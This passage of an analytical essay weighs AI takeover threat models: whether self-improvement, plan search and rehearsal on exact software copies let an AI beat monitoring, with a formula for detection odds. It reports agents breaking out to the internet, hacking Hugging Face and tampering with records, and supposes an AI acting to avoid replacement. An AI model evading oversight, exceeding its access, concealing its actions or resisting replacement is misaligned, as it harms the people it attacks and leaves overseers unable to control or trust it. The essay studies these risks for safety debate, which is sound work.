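1. AI research accelerates sharply.
2. One AI system or one developer gains a large lead over everyone else.
3. The aims of the system, or of the people using it, are harmful.
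4. The system finds a plan that other people don't foresee or can't stop.
5. The plan works with few trials in the real world.

Only some of these claims depend on self-improvement or plan search.

| Claim | Does it need self-improvement? | Does it need plan search? |
|---|---|---|
| AI research accelerates | Yes, if it is to keep accelerating without more staff or chips | No, though search finds many of the improvements |
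| A large lead | No, since money, chips or secrecy could also produce one | No |
| Harmful aims | No | No |
| A plan people don't foresee or can't stop | No, if people build a capable enough system themselves | Usually, though speed or sheer numbers might be enough |
| Success with few real trials | No | Yes, with accurate predictions or exact rehearsals |

Five claims can each be likely even though all five are unlikely to be true together. If each has an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all five are true is 33%. If each has a 50% chance, it is 3%. But a low probability for this chain of claims wouldn't show that AI is safe, because AI could also cause a catastrophe in other ways.

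### From faster research to a large lead

METR estimates that Anthropic improves its models about twice as fast as before. That is some evidence of acceleration, but a decisive lead would probably take much more acceleration than this. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) calculates that fully automated research could become ten times as fast as today's within about 17 months. The paper's 22 authors include Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic, and Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who helped invent modern neural networks.

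The calculation uses Ho and Whitfill's estimates of the return to research in three fields of AI, which range from 1.2 to 1.9. It assumes that the return stays that high and that shortages of chips and data don't hold back progress. Chan and colleagues call the evidence preliminary. For two of the three fields, the 90% range extends below 1, where progress would fade, and past growth in computing power may have inflated all three estimates.

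Acceleration would widen any existing lead. At ten times today's pace, a developer three months ahead of its rivals would be ahead by as much progress as now takes two and a half years. The lead would be smaller if rivals could copy the developer's methods, or if laboratories learned as much from one another as in Burtsev's example of an open research community.

The prospect of a decisive lead could be dangerous even before any state has one. Chan and colleagues warn that if a state seemed about to turn a modest advantage in military research into a decisive one, its rivals might threaten it or attack first.

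### Harmful aims

Some people would certainly use a powerful AI to do harm. Chan and colleagues worry about people with secret or privileged access to the best systems. They also point out that anyone trying to seize power would need fewer people to cooperate once AI ran the main functions of the state.

Whether an AI would have harmful aims of its own is more controversial. *But why would the AI kill us?* argues that an AI wouldn't need to be hostile, because one that was truly indifferent to people would destroy them while pursuing something else. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* questions whether a superhuman AI would pursue goals at all, though it treats this as a gap in the argument for existential risk that someone may be able to fill.

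The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are more sceptical. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that organisations trust a system with important decisions only after it has done well at less important ones. If a robot stole paperclips because it had been told to fetch them quickly, no one would trust it with anything more valuable. An AI might behave well only until it had power, but they consider such deception an engineering problem that developers can work on by testing the system and examining its internals.

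This argument works better for a hospital that is buying software than for an AI company, which uses its newest models before anyone else does. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents were supposed to work separately on security tests. Instead they coordinated, got onto the internet without permission, broke into the AI company Hugging Face and tried to tamper with the records of what they had done. This happened before any customer had decided to trust the agents with anything. But investigators could still reconstruct much of what had happened, so the agents weren't good at hiding it.

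Self-improvement could make harmful aims harder to remove. Chan and colleagues warn that as people do less of the research, they may lose the expertise to notice problems, and a misaligned AI could pass its aims on to the successors it helps build.

### A plan that people can't stop

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the most pessimistic case in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that a superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would kill everyone, because training produces systems whose aims nobody chose and nobody can reliably inspect. They don't claim to know what plan it would use, just as someone playing against a top chess program can't predict its moves but can safely predict that they will lose.

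In a critical essay reproduced in *Mechanize Work's essay on unfalsifiable doom*, the company Mechanize calls the book the closest thing to a canonical case for AI doom. The complaint that this case is unfalsifiable has some force here, because if a critic shows that one plan would fail, Yudkowsky and Soares can always reply that a superintelligence would think of a better one.

The chess comparison also favors the AI because both sides start with equal pieces. Even the best program, left with only a king, would lose to an amateur who had a queen and knew the basic checkmate. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the important quantity is power, the ability to change one's surroundings, and that people can keep AI from getting too much of it. The usual reply is that a far more intelligent system would be better at acquiring power.

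An older post, *Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk*, argues that an AI would need more resources to become smarter but would have to get them with the intelligence it already had, and that its attempts would make people suspicious. This seems less reassuring now that companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars on chips for AI, though the argument still applies to resources that people wouldn't willingly hand over. The post also notes that no program had taught itself chess from the rules alone, which AlphaZero has since done.

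The risk depends heavily on how many real tasks resemble chess, where computers far surpass people. Narayanan and Kapoor think few do. They predict that AI won't do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading anyone to act against their own interests, because they think people are already close to the limit in both. If they are right, even a very long search would give an AI only a small advantage in strategy.

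An AI might also be very good at research but bad at taking over the world. *The bullseye framework* argues that developers fix the flaws that affect an AI's intended work and leave the others. But it also gives the counterargument that companies may deliberately train AI in many of the skills a takeover would require, such as strategic planning and getting people to do things.

### Could it work without trial and error?

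In 2022, Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* argued that people would have to align the first dangerous AI correctly on the first try. A week later, *Contra EY* asked whether such an AI could destroy humanity without trial and error. A commenter on *We will be around in 30 years* argued that the AI would also have to succeed on its first try. To learn enough, the commenter said, it would have to run many experiments without anyone noticing, and some of the information it received might be fake.

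Trials can reveal a plan in several ways. A failure may do damage that someone investigates, and gathering data may involve unusual purchases or requests for access. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, and each failure has a probability q of exposing the planner, which ends the attempts. If the planner keeps trying until it succeeds or someone catches it, its chance of success is

p / (p + q − pq)

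| Chance that one attempt works | If 1% of failures expose it | If 10% do | If 50% do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99% | 91% | 67% |
| 10% | 92% | 53% | 18% |
| 1% | 50% | 9% | 2% |

A poor planner can succeed if people rarely notice its failures. Good monitoring stops most planners that need many attempts, but it is much less effective against one whose first attempt will probably work. The formula leaves out learning, which could help either side, since the planner learns from its failures and defenders learn from the ones they notice.

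An AI could skip the trials if it could predict well enough. But chaos and missing facts limit forecasts of what people will do, and no controlled comparison has shown that strategies chosen in simulation beat real opponents. Backup plans would improve the AI's odds. If three independent plans each have a 50% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is about 88%, provided the first failure doesn't alert anyone to the other two.

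Trials might also look harmless, since an AI that answers customers' questions all day learns a lot about people without doing anything suspicious. But it learns mostly how people behave when they trust it, and that kind of experience didn't protect the newsroom shop from the journalists.

*Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, argues that a very fast thinker would need less time for experiments. Such a thinker could run many tests at once, even if that made the results hard to untangle, or look for faster ways to run them. This is plausible, and it weakens the claim that experiments would take an AI as long as they take people. But running a hundred tests at once could attract as much attention as running them one after another, and someone still has to provide the equipment.

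An AI might act before it was confident of success. If it expected its developers to replace it next month, it might prefer a 10% chance of success to none. In that case, the early attempts would mostly fail, and people would probably get some warning.

### Rehearsing on an exact copy

Software is unusual because a planner can copy the program itself. A program that starts in the same state and receives the same inputs normally does the same thing every time, and copying it takes almost no effort. A plan that works on an exact copy therefore works on the original too, with no sim-to-real gap.

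A planner can also rehearse without being noticed. Suppose the outcome depends partly on timing, and the planner wants to be 95% sure that its method works at least nine times in ten. It needs 29 successes in a row. On a private copy, this might take minutes and nobody would know. In the real world, if each trial had a 2% chance of attracting attention, there would be a 44% chance of someone noticing at least one of the 29.

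A successful rehearsal, though, shows only that the plan works on the part of the system the planner copied, and often the planner can't make an exact copy. Anyone can download a public program, but a company's running system also has private settings, connections to other systems and staff who watch it. The company may also have updated the system since the planner copied it.

Defenders can also rehearse, by looking for weaknesses in their own systems and testing a repair on a copy before installing it. Narayanan and Kapoor think this often gives defenders the advantage, and they cite Google's use of language models to find security flaws in open-source software. Chan and colleagues agree that defence could keep pace with attack in software because AI can speed up both, but they note that organisations may still be slow to act on what AI finds.

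Plans that involve laboratories, factories or crowds are much harder to rehearse. Cells take time to grow, a factory needs suppliers and workers who may ask questions, and a crowd that has seen a trick once may react differently the second time. Narayanan and Kapoor compare AlphaZero with self-driving cars. Both improved through a loop of practice and better data, but AlphaZero needed hours and the cars needed more than two decades, because each round of real driving had to be safe. They expect that societies won't let AI rapidly scale up experiments on people.

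So a plan that began in software would still meet most of the usual obstacles when it had to move into the physical world. An attack confined to software could still do great harm, since hospitals, banks and power companies depend on software. AI research is also mostly done in software, apart from its expensive training runs, which is one reason Chan and colleagues expect AI to take over that research before most other work.

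### Is AI a normal technology?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that even if AI methods improved arbitrarily fast, the effects on society would take decades, because people have to build applications and organisations have to change how they work. Factories took nearly 40 years to get much benefit from electricity, since they first had to redesign their buildings and jobs around it.

They call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could settle whether it is. Their example is an asteroid that astronomers gave a 2% chance of hitting the Earth. It was either going to hit or not, and better measurements settled which. A speculative risk isn't necessarily small, and it can be worth spending a lot of money to find out whether it is real. They also leave military AI out of their analysis, which is a large omission when assessing catastrophic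 risk.

*AI is not normal technology* objects that a technology can start gradually and still end up unlike earlier ones. *Grounded Scaling* (2026) accepts that institutions adopt technology slowly but predicts a sudden change in what AI agents can do once their environment checks their work reliably enough. It proposes a measurement to test this and promises to withdraw the claim if agents improve smoothly instead.

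Slow adoption is a good reason to doubt that AI will transform the whole economy within a year, but a weaker reason to dismiss the risk of catastrophe. Most firms may take decades to reorganise around AI, but a catastrophe might need only one reckless developer or one hostile user who adopts it early.

### The danger of speed alone

Fast progress could be dangerous even if no AI ever found a brilliant plan. Suppose a thorough safety test takes 12 weeks. A company that finishes a new model every 24 weeks has the results well before the next model is ready, but one that finishes a model every four weeks will have built three more by the time it gets the results, unless it waits. If AI research ran ten times as fast as it does today, 20 years' worth of progress at the current pace would happen during the two years it took to pass a law.

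Some protections are also slower than the threats they address. Chan and colleagues give the example of viruses and vaccines. AI could speed up the design of both, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture vaccines and give them to one person at a time. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Forethought expects more generally that self-improvement will speed up whatever creates risk more than whatever reduces it.

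Institutions learn by trial and error too. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* imagines decades of scientific and technological progress in a few years or months. Governments would have to decide questions such as what rights digital beings have and who owns resources in space, without time for long debate or for trying a policy and correcting it. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic says that full self-improvement isn't inevitable but could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for.

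This danger needs fewer assumptions than the chain of five claims, because it doesn't require one developer to pull far ahead or an AI to fool everyone. But it is less clear how it would lead to catastrophe, and people would have more chances to recover along the way. Chan and colleagues list several reasons it may not happen. AI could become superhuman in mathematics and software long before it did in other fields, real experiments and supply chains could slow new technology down, and AI could speed up safety research and the work of governments.

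Even Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had long expected AI to take off fairly gradually, said in September 2026 that he saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon, according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026). OpenAI, whose safety team he was joining, has said that any decision to pursue rapid self-improvement must depend on "our ability to preserve human control", according to ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026).

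Chan and colleagues want governments to prepare in advance, because normal policymaking would be too slow once an intelligence explosion began. They suggest making companies report how much of their research AI does, and considering limits on how much AI capabilities may increase in a given period. They admit that a government could abuse these powers by slowing down every company except its favourite.

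Narayanan and Kapoor also support more transparency but oppose limiting powerful AI to a few people or organizations. Wide access gives more people the chance to build a system that nobody can control, which is a reason to restrict access if such a system is the main danger. But if the main danger is people using AI to gain power over others, restrictions could help those who already have it.
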